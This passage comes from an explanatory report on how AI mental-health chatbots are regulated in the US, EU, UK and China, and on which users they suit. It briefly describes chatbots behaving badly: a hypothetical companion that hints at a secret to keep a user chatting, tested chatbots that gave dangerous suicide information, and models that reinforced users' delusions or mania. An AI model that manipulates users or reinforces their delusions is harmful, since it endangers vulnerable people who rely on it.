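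Two other FDA projects could matter sooner. The agency plans to publish guidance on the clinical evidence it expects for digital mental health treatments, but has given no date. It has also opened a pilot programme called TEMPO for digital devices, including ones for depression or anxiety. Devices in the pilot must be intended for use alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment, which rules out chatbots that people download and use alone.

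### Why did Woebot close its app?

Woebot closed its app on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, attributed the decision largely to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for authorisation. She also said that AI was developing faster than the FDA could decide how to regulate it. The company could have built a better chatbot with an LLM, but it had no clear way to get one authorised as a treatment.

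ChatGPT meanwhile remained available to people with depression, because OpenAI sells it as a general-purpose assistant. The requirements were therefore hardest on a company that wanted to make a medical claim and prove it. This shows that strict rules for products sold as treatments can leave people with less tested alternatives, though it doesn't show that the FDA should have lowered its standards.

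### What are the rules for companions?

Companion chatbot laws regulate the chatbot's relationship with its user rather than therapy. New York and California were the first states to pass them, in 2025. Moen counts twelve such laws in eleven states. They require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. California's law defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, including meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over many conversations.

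These laws have support from both parties. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that six Democratic-controlled states and eight Republican-controlled states passed companion chatbot "or similar" laws in 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states in the first half of the year. The first count is probably higher at least partly because it includes similar laws.

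According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), Georgia's law also covers chatbots built into other platforms, while Washington's requires companion chatbots to detect and respond to users who express thoughts of self-harm. Requiring a chatbot to refer users to a crisis helpline is a modest requirement, since people in crisis may not call.

China regulates the relationship more closely. Its interim measures on human-like AI services, which took effect in July 2026, require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI and to remind them after two hours of continuous use. Companies must also give users an easy way to leave, and they can't offer virtual partners to children.

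### How do the EU and the UK regulate influence?

The EU's AI Act bans some methods of influence in any kind of product. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, changes their behaviour, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It applies even if the company didn't intend the harm. Article 5 also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation in ways that cause such harm.

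The requirement of significant harm excludes a lot of manipulation. A companion chatbot that hints at a secret to keep a user chatting is tricking her, but that alone is unlikely to break the law. Persuading her to stop taking her medication might well break it.

Under Recital 29, which helps explain the Act, the ban should not affect lawful psychological treatment that follows medical standards, such as obtaining the patient's explicit consent. This protects ordinary therapy, which often causes distress on purpose, for example by exposing patients to what they fear. A company can't rely on the recital just by calling its app therapeutic, because the treatment has to comply with medical law and standards.

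The European Commission's guidelines discuss a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. They conclude that the discomfort of quitting wouldn't count as significant harm, because it is temporary and the benefits outweigh it. The chatbot would be legal under this ban, but it would still fail a test that required users to know and accept how it worked.

In the UK, as in the United States, a mental health app is a medical device only if it has a medical purpose. Under 2025 guidance from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, whether an app qualifies also depends on how much the software does. A digital leaflet about depression is unlikely to qualify, but a chatbot that tailors treatment to each patient probably would.

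The UK's Online Safety Act focuses on content that users share with each other and on search services, so it doesn't clearly cover a chatbot that only talks to one person. In February 2026, the government announced it would close this gap by making all chatbot providers follow the Act's rules on illegal content. Those rules can deal with a chatbot that encourages suicide, but not one that is merely useless or makes someone dependent on it.

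### What if a company changes only the label?

Suppose a company builds one chatbot from an LLM, with a memory and instructions to use CBT exercises. It then sells the chatbot under three descriptions without changing anything else. The table shows how the rules would probably apply:

| Rule | "Helps with everyday stress" | "Treats depression" | "A friend who's always there" |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Usually exempt if the risk is low | Device that needs authorisation | Usually not a device |
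| Illinois | Probably allowed as self-help | Illegal unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy | Probably allowed |
| Nevada | Illegal if the CBT instructions amount to professional care | Illegal | Illegal if the CBT instructions amount to professional care |
| Tennessee | Allowed | Allowed if the company doesn't present it as a professional | Allowed |
| Utah | Conditions apply if people would expect help with a condition | Conditions apply | Conditions apply only if people would expect help with a condition |
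| California's companion law | May apply | May apply | Applies |
| EU ban on harmful manipulation | Applies | Applies, but lawful treatment is protected | Applies |

The "treats depression" version would need the FDA's authorisation even in Tennessee and Utah, because state law doesn't replace federal law. FDA clearance would also exempt it from Rhode Island's ban, but not from Illinois's.

A user with depression would get the same replies from all three versions. But the company would face far fewer rules if it avoided the word "depression", and the user would have less reason to expect evidence that the chatbot worked. Nevada's rule on programming and California's definition of a companion are harder to avoid because they depend on what the system does. However, Nevada's rule probably misses general-purpose assistants that nobody programmed specifically for therapy.

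### Should states ban AI therapy or regulate it?

Supporters of a ban include professional associations and the legislators who sponsored these laws. *AI regulation in Nevada*, from the state's association of social workers (NASW Nevada), welcomes the law for ensuring that professionals, "not machines", deliver care. Maine House Democrats' *Kuhn presents measure to clarify how AI can be used* describes Representative Amy Kuhn's bill as a way to stop chatbots from replacing human therapists. The stated purpose of Vermont's law is to prevent psychological harm, including suicide.

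The best argument for requiring a licence is that it makes someone responsible. A therapist has to meet training requirements and can lose the licence for serious misconduct, whereas a user harmed by a chatbot may have to sue, as several bereaved families have. Patients also can't easily tell a good therapy chatbot from a bad one, so a warning label may not protect them.

Supporters also have motives besides safety. *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (National Law Review, 2025) quotes a description of the Illinois law as protecting both patients and the jobs of the state's mental health providers. The safety argument could still be right, but this is a reason to check whether a restriction helps patients or only therapists.

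The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues in *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* that the ban could deny residents a safe and effective treatment and prevent products from improving. Rather than ban therapy chatbots, Utah's legislature let companies offer them under certain conditions.

The claim that these chatbots are safe and effective goes beyond the evidence from trials. But even if therapy chatbots are no better than ChatGPT, banning them may move people to products that weren't designed for therapy, without helping them see a therapist. After Ash left the market, many of its users turned to general-purpose assistants, which most of these bans probably don't cover.

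Regulated access makes more sense if companies have to show that their products work. Utah requires testing only from companies that want to use its optional legal defence, and the FDA hasn't yet set out what evidence it would accept for an LLM. States that prefer a ban can at least exempt supervised research, as Vermont and Rhode Island do, because without an exemption it is harder to find out whether the ban is still justified.

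## How should one decide where such a tool belongs?

A chatbot that encourages people to take on more activities may help an adult with mild low mood, but could seriously harm someone in a manic episode. Where a chatbot belongs therefore depends on who will use it, for what purpose, and what help they would get without it. Professional bodies and researchers have published several sets of criteria for deciding this.

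### What do the published criteria recommend?

The most cautious guidance is the American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025). The association advises people not to rely on general-purpose chatbots or wellness apps for psychological treatment. It accepts these tools as a supplement to ongoing treatment with a therapist, and asks patients to tell their therapists which ones they use.

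In *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare* (2024), Stade, Stirman and colleagues proposed bringing LLMs into therapy in three stages, much as carmakers have added automation to driving. In insomnia treatment, for example, an assistive LLM would collect the patient's sleep diary before a session. A collaborative LLM would draft a new sleep schedule for the therapist to check and adjust. A fully autonomous LLM would deliver the whole course of treatment without a therapist reviewing it first. Stade and colleagues thought assistive and collaborative systems were probably more appropriate in the short and medium term.

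Many users have gone straight to the autonomous stage by discussing their depression with ChatGPT, with no therapist checking the replies.

*Responsible and innovative AI for mental health care* (Paulus, Torous and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that sorts tools by what they do. Tier 0 tools give general information, Tier 1 tools guide self-help, Tier 2 tools support the treatment of people with a diagnosis, and Tier 3 tools can influence clinical decisions, such as who needs urgent help. Makers of Tier 0 tools would have to show that the content is accurate and that people can use the tool. Tier 2 and 3 tools would need trials that also measure safety. Paulus and colleagues want makers to keep looking for harm after release, as drug companies do with medicines.

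According to all three proposals, a chatbot must recognise users in danger, and it can sound like a therapist without being an effective one. A later framework from Stade and other colleagues, *Readiness Evaluation for AI-Mental Health Deployment and Implementation (READI)*, lists six criteria: safety, privacy, equity, effectiveness, engagement and implementation.

The main disagreement is about people who have no therapist. *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change* accepts chatbots for low to moderate distress, when the user wants to put feelings into words, calm down or practise a skill. The association's advisory accepts them only alongside a therapist, which excludes most people with depression. Its later guide for users, from 2026, seems less strict. According to eMHIC's *APA Releases Practical Guide for Using AI Safely in Mental Health*, it accepts using AI to organise thoughts,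 explore coping strategies and prepare for appointments.

The proposals also differ on what chatbots should be compared with. Stade and colleagues would compare them with actual human care, including its mistakes. The association wants researchers to compare them with the best-supported treatments, once early studies show that the chatbots work without doing harm. A chatbot could do worse than those treatments and still be better than any care a particular person can get.

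Psychologists' opinions also depend on the patient. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports a survey of 1,242 psychologists in April 2026. In it, 54% were comfortable with some patients using chatbots and 93% were concerned about certain patients using them, so at least 47% held both views. Only about 6% of the psychologists invited took part, so the percentages may not represent the profession.

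### Which questions should one ask, and in what order?

The criteria can be turned into seven questions:

1. Who chose the aim? Someone who wants to sleep better has chosen it herself. If a parent, an employer or the chatbot's maker chose it, she should know and agree.
2. Is there evidence for this group and this product? A few products have been through trials, but Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling*, reviewed studies of 20 counselling systems and found no registered randomised trials. Laboratory tests are a poor substitute. Paulus and colleagues cite a study in which AI systems that had diagnosed well in tests did no better than chance once ordinary people used them.
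3. What would the person otherwise get? It might be a therapist next week, a therapist next year, a workbook, a friend or nothing.
4. How bad is the worst likely failure? Stade and colleagues would tolerate a chatbot that gets the name of a patient's partner wrong, but not one that misses a mention of suicide. Makers can look for dangerous failures by simulating users with particular conditions, as in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*.
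5. Can a human notice the failure and step in? It isn't enough to have a therapist nominally in charge. Stade and colleagues warn that busy therapists may stop checking an LLM's work, especially if managers give them more patients because they have its help.
6. Who profits from longer use? Stade and colleagues note that popular anxiety apps rarely include exposure, although it is one of the best-supported treatments, perhaps because developers fear that users won't like it.
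7. Who sees the data? The association warns that companies record what users disclose and can use it to build commercial profiles. It recommends making the most protective settings the default and banning the sale of such data.

The aim comes first because it determines what counts as evidence and as failure. Tears may mean progress in exposure therapy, but not after a conversation meant to cheer someone up. Stade and colleagues put safety first, which makes sense for developers who already know what they are building. Even when the aim comes first, a chatbot doesn't belong in a setting where the worst likely failure is severe and nobody could notice it in time, however good the other answers are.

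### How strong is the argument from access?

Most people with a mental disorder don't have the option of seeing a good therapist instead of using a chatbot. According to the World Health Organization's *World mental health today* (2025), only 9% of people with major depression get minimally adequate treatment, and 71% of people with psychosis get no mental health services. Low-income countries have just over one mental health worker of any kind per 100,000 people, compared with more than 60 in high-income countries.

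Nearly one in seven people worldwide had a mental disorder in 2021. At that rate, about 140,000 people in a city of a million would have a disorder. In a low-income country, that city would have little more than ten workers to treat them. If each worker held 1,200 sessions a year, each person could have one session about every 12 years. More money would help, but WHO's *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions* (2025) reports that governments typically spend 2% of their health budgets on mental health, the same share as in 2017.

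Rich countries have long waits too. According to the NHS Alliance, 417,996 children and young people in England were waiting for a first contact with mental health services in the three months to April 2026, up from 359,141 a year earlier. The median wait so far was 328 days.

That doesn't mean a child referred today will typically wait 11 months. NHS Providers, which represents health service trusts, gives a median wait of 14 days for children and young people who got support between December 2024 and February 2025. Both figures can be right, because slow cases pile up in a queue. Suppose a clinic gets ten referrals a week and sees nine of the children after two weeks and the tenth after 100. The median wait among the children it sees is two weeks. But at any moment its queue contains 18 children who will wait two weeks and 100 who will wait 100 weeks, and the median time they have waited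 so far is about 41 weeks.

Rethink Mental Illness' *How long are NHS mental health waiting lists?* reports that 16,522 people were still waiting for treatment after 18 months. Shrinking services alone don't explain such long waits. NHS England's *NHS Mental Health Dashboard* shows that 879,955 under-18s had at least one contact with services in the year to March 2026, 71% more than before the current expansion began.

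These figures are a strong argument for chatbots. A chatbot can talk to thousands of people at once, at any hour, for very little money. If it helps even slightly, withholding it because a therapist would be better harms people who were never going to see a therapist. Waiting for perfect evidence also leaves people ill in the meantime. Two in five psychologists in the association's survey were optimistic that chatbots could help patients when no professional is available.

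But a large treatment gap supports using a chatbot only if the chatbot is better than nothing for the person who would use it. That is plausible for mild depression but much less so for psychosis, even though most people with psychosis also go untreated.

The places with the greatest need may be the least able to use chatbots safely. Paulus and colleagues note that health systems with the worst staff shortages may have the fewest people to test and monitor AI. The American Psychological Association adds that the models behind chatbots learn mostly from English-language, Western text, so they may give poor advice elsewhere.

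### Could a cheap tool displace care?

A chatbot can displace care in two ways. Someone may put off seeing a therapist because the chatbot makes life just bearable, or a health service may hire fewer therapists because it has bought a chatbot. The association warns that AI "must not become an excuse to disinvest" in human staff. This is a warning rather than a finding, but a manager with a long waiting list and a small budget would obviously be tempted to cut staff.

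The benefit of a chatbot depends on what care the person would otherwise receive. Suppose a chatbot lowers a person's PHQ-9 depression score by 1 point more than no care would, which is roughly the average in trials of generative chatbots. Suppose also that a therapist would lower it by 3 points more than no care, a figure chosen only for illustration. Using the chatbot would then leave the person 1 point better off if they would otherwise get no care, but 2 points worse off if they would otherwise see the therapist.

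| What the person would otherwise get | Effect of using the chatbot instead |
|---|---|
| No care | 1 − 0 = 1 point better |
| A therapist | 1 − 3 = 2 points worse |

If 100 people use the chatbot and *d* of them would otherwise have seen a therapist, the total benefit is (100 − *d*) − 2*d*, or 100 − 3*d* points. The group gains 40 points if *d* is 20 and loses 20 points if *d* is 40. The chatbot does more harm than good if it replaces therapy for more than a third of its users.

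That limit depends on the chatbot's true benefit, which is uncertain. If the benefit is only half a point, the limit falls to about 17 people in 100. If the chatbot has no benefit, any displacement does harm. A total can also obscure who is harmed, because the people who lose a therapist may be more ill than those who gain a chatbot.

Chatbots don't necessarily displace human care. In the small trial that Cavalera and colleagues describe, more people in the chatbot group than in the waitlist group later entered care. A health service that buys a chatbot could publish how many therapists it employs and how many patients they see, so people can tell whether the chatbot is adding to care or replacing it.

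### Where do young people want a chatbot?

For *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence*, Poulsen, Hickie and colleagues (2026) held online workshops with 32 young people in Australia. Those who gave their age were 18 to 30, and most had experienced mental health problems. The participants tried Mia, a chatbot originally built for professionals, and discussed where something like it would fit into a youth mental health service.

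They mostly wanted help with getting and using care:

| Stage | What the chatbot could do |
|---|---|
| Before contacting a service | Help people work out whether they need help and compare services without committing to one |
| Joining a service | Explain the process, help with forms and book a first appointment |
| Before a session | Send reminders about appointments and therapy homework |
| In a crisis | Suggest ways to cope and give contact details for emergency help |
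| During treatment | Track symptoms, explain treatments and update recommendations |

The participants thought a chatbot should sound warm but act as a guide, not a friend. They also feared that services might use a humanlike chatbot to justify giving people less access to clinicians.

The patients wanted the chatbot to remember their history, because retelling it to each new clinician is tiring and can be traumatic. The American Psychological Association recommends limiting chatbots' memory so that users don't feel they have a continuing relationship with one. A service can meet both aims if it stores a history that patients can read and correct, and the chatbot never tells them it missed them.

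The participants proposed keeping conversations private but giving clinicians summaries and warnings of risk. This is a sensible compromise, but a summary can reveal as much as a transcript. If a clinician reads in it that a patient drinks before work, hiding the exact words protects very little. The service could let patients check each summary before a clinician sees it, except in an emergency.

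The study is small and covers only chatbots inside a mental health service, so it can't show what a 15-year-old wants from a companion on her phone.

### Should an adult with mild low mood use one?

An adult with mild low mood can reasonably try a therapy chatbot for a few weeks. He has chosen the aim, trials suggest a small benefit, and the worst likely outcome is some wasted time or poor advice. He could fill in the PHQ-9 at the start and again after a month, and see a doctor if his score hasn't improved. *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change* lists signs that a chatbot isn't enough, including distress that grows despite repeated use and increasing reliance on it without improvement in daily life.

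The weakest premise is that he needs a chatbot. Limbic Care had no clear advantage over a workbook with the same exercises, and a paper workbook doesn't send his thoughts to a company. If he would complete the workbook, it is probably the better choice.

### What about a patient who already has a therapist?

Where the law allows it, a patient can benefit from using a chatbot between sessions if she and her therapist agree on its purpose. Stade and colleagues give the example of a CBT worksheet on which a patient lists "I've always felt this way" as evidence that she is unlovable. An LLM could explain that evidence means facts, then ask her for some. The association suggests that a patient with social anxiety could practise introductions with a chatbot, as long as she then tries them with people.

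This use has the best protection against failure because a trained person sees the patient regularly. But that protection works only if the therapist knows about the chatbot and has time to ask about it, which is the weakest assumption here. About a third of psychologists in the association's survey had patients who used AI as an additional mental health professional, a much bigger role than helping with homework.

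Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* that clinicians ask how patients use AI, why they use it, how attached they are to it, whether it affects their sense of reality or their safety, and how it affects their daily lives. A therapist could cover all five topics in a few minutes.

### Can a chatbot help someone on a waiting list?

A chatbot makes sense as a stopgap for someone on a waiting list, provided she keeps her place. By the earlier calculation, she gains a point while she waits and loses nothing, because she still sees the therapist later. The American Psychological Association lists the safety and effectiveness of this use as an open research question, so the service should treat it as a trial and record the results.

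The weakest premise is that the service will notice if she gets worse. People on a waiting list have often been referred because they are quite ill, and they may deteriorate over many months. Without regular checks and follow-up, the chatbot mainly makes the wait look more acceptable, so the service could ask her to complete the PHQ-9 every month and phone her if her score rises sharply or she reports thoughts of suicide or self-harm in the last question.

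### Should a teenager have a companion chatbot?

Teenagers shouldn't use chatbots designed for romance or unlimited companionship. The developer usually chooses the chatbot's aim and profits when teenagers use it longer, and parents can't easily notice when a conversation goes wrong. In a survey by the American Psychiatric Association (2026), 78% of psychiatrists supported age restrictions for chatbots. That is professional opinion rather than evidence of harm, and most trials of companion chatbots have involved adults.

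The weakest premise is that without the app she would talk to a person. The American Psychological Association reports that a third of teenagers would rather discuss something serious with an AI companion than with a person, and recognises that some have no other safe, private outlet. Parents who find the app should therefore ask what their daughter gets from it before deleting it. If she uses it because she can't talk at home, deleting it won't give her someone else to talk to, and she needs a school counsellor, a relative or a youth helpline.

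### What if the user has psychosis or mania?

Someone with psychosis or mania shouldn't have open-ended conversations with a chatbot about their beliefs or plans, because the worst likely failure is severe and they may be unable to recognise it. *Technological folie à deux* argues that the risk of a chatbot strengthening false beliefs is probably greatest for people who are already vulnerable. A tool with a narrow purpose, such as reminding a patient about appointments, is much less risky.

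The weakest premise is that current models are still dangerous enough to justify this advice. In Transluce's tests, the best of the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in only about 2% of the relevant simulated conversations. But people in a manic episode may have many conversations. If each carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of at least one failure in 50 conversations would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real conversations aren't independent, and a single bad reply may do no harm, so this is only a rough guide.

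The advice is also hard to follow because someone who is becoming manic may feel better than ever. He and his family should therefore agree on it while he is well.

### What about someone in a suicidal crisis?

A chatbot shouldn't be the only help for someone in a suicidal crisis. Someone in immediate danger should contact emergency services or a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that in tests of commercial chatbots, some gave dangerous information and some failed to direct people to help. Paulus and colleagues add that models can miss indirect signs, such as hopelessness or a feeling of being a burden.

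If someone in crisis is already talking to a chatbot, the best thing it can do is help them reach a person. It could ask who is nearby, help write a message to that person, and keep talking with the user until someone answers. The weakest assumption here is that a person is available and that the user will accept their help. None of the people in Ajmani and colleagues' survey reported calling a helpline.

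Specialised tools may eventually do more. Paulus and colleagues cite a trial of a digital suicide-prevention treatment that showed no significant benefit overall, although the rate of attempts was 58% lower among people who had attempted suicide before. This subgroup result may be due to chance, so it justifies another trial but not reliance on an app.

### Should an employer offer one to staff?

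An employer can offer a therapy chatbot if using it is voluntary and the employer learns nothing about individuals. The chatbot's aim needs particular care because the employer and the employee may want different things. An employer may want fewer sick days, while an employee may need to refuse extra work or quit. A chatbot that only taught her to tolerate 60-hour weeks would benefit the employer and harm her.

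The American Psychological Association addresses its advisory partly to employers but sets no rule on what they may see. The young Australians' compromise wouldn't work at work, because a clinician needs a summary of a patient's problems to treat her, but a manager could use the same summary to decide whom to promote or dismiss.

Even group statistics can identify people. If a report shows that six members of a team used the app in March and five in April, and only one person left in between, her manager can guess that she was a user. The company should get only occasional totals for a large workforce, and the contract should forbid the app's maker to share anything more detailed. The weakest assumption here is that these protections will hold, because employees usually can't inspect the contract or the data. An employee who doubts the protections can choose a workbook or a counsellor outside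 the company.

### How do the seven verdicts compare?

The last column shows whether the verdict changes if the person would otherwise get no care.

| User | Verdict | Weakest premise | If the alternative is no care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with mild low mood | Yes, for a few weeks at first | The chatbot adds something to a workbook | The case is stronger |
| Patient between sessions | Yes, if the therapist agrees | The therapist has time to check | Doesn't apply |
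| Person on a waiting list | Yes, as a stopgap | Someone will notice if she gets worse | This is already her situation |
| Teenager with a companion | No | She would talk to a person instead | Still no, but she needs another private outlet |
| Person with psychosis or mania | No open-ended conversations | Current models are still dangerous enough | Still no, because it may be worse than nothing |
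| Person in a suicidal crisis | Only as a way to reach a person | A person is available and the user will accept help | Uncertain, and finding a person remains the priority |
| Employee | Yes, if voluntary and private | The privacy protections will hold | The case is stronger, but privacy matters just as much |
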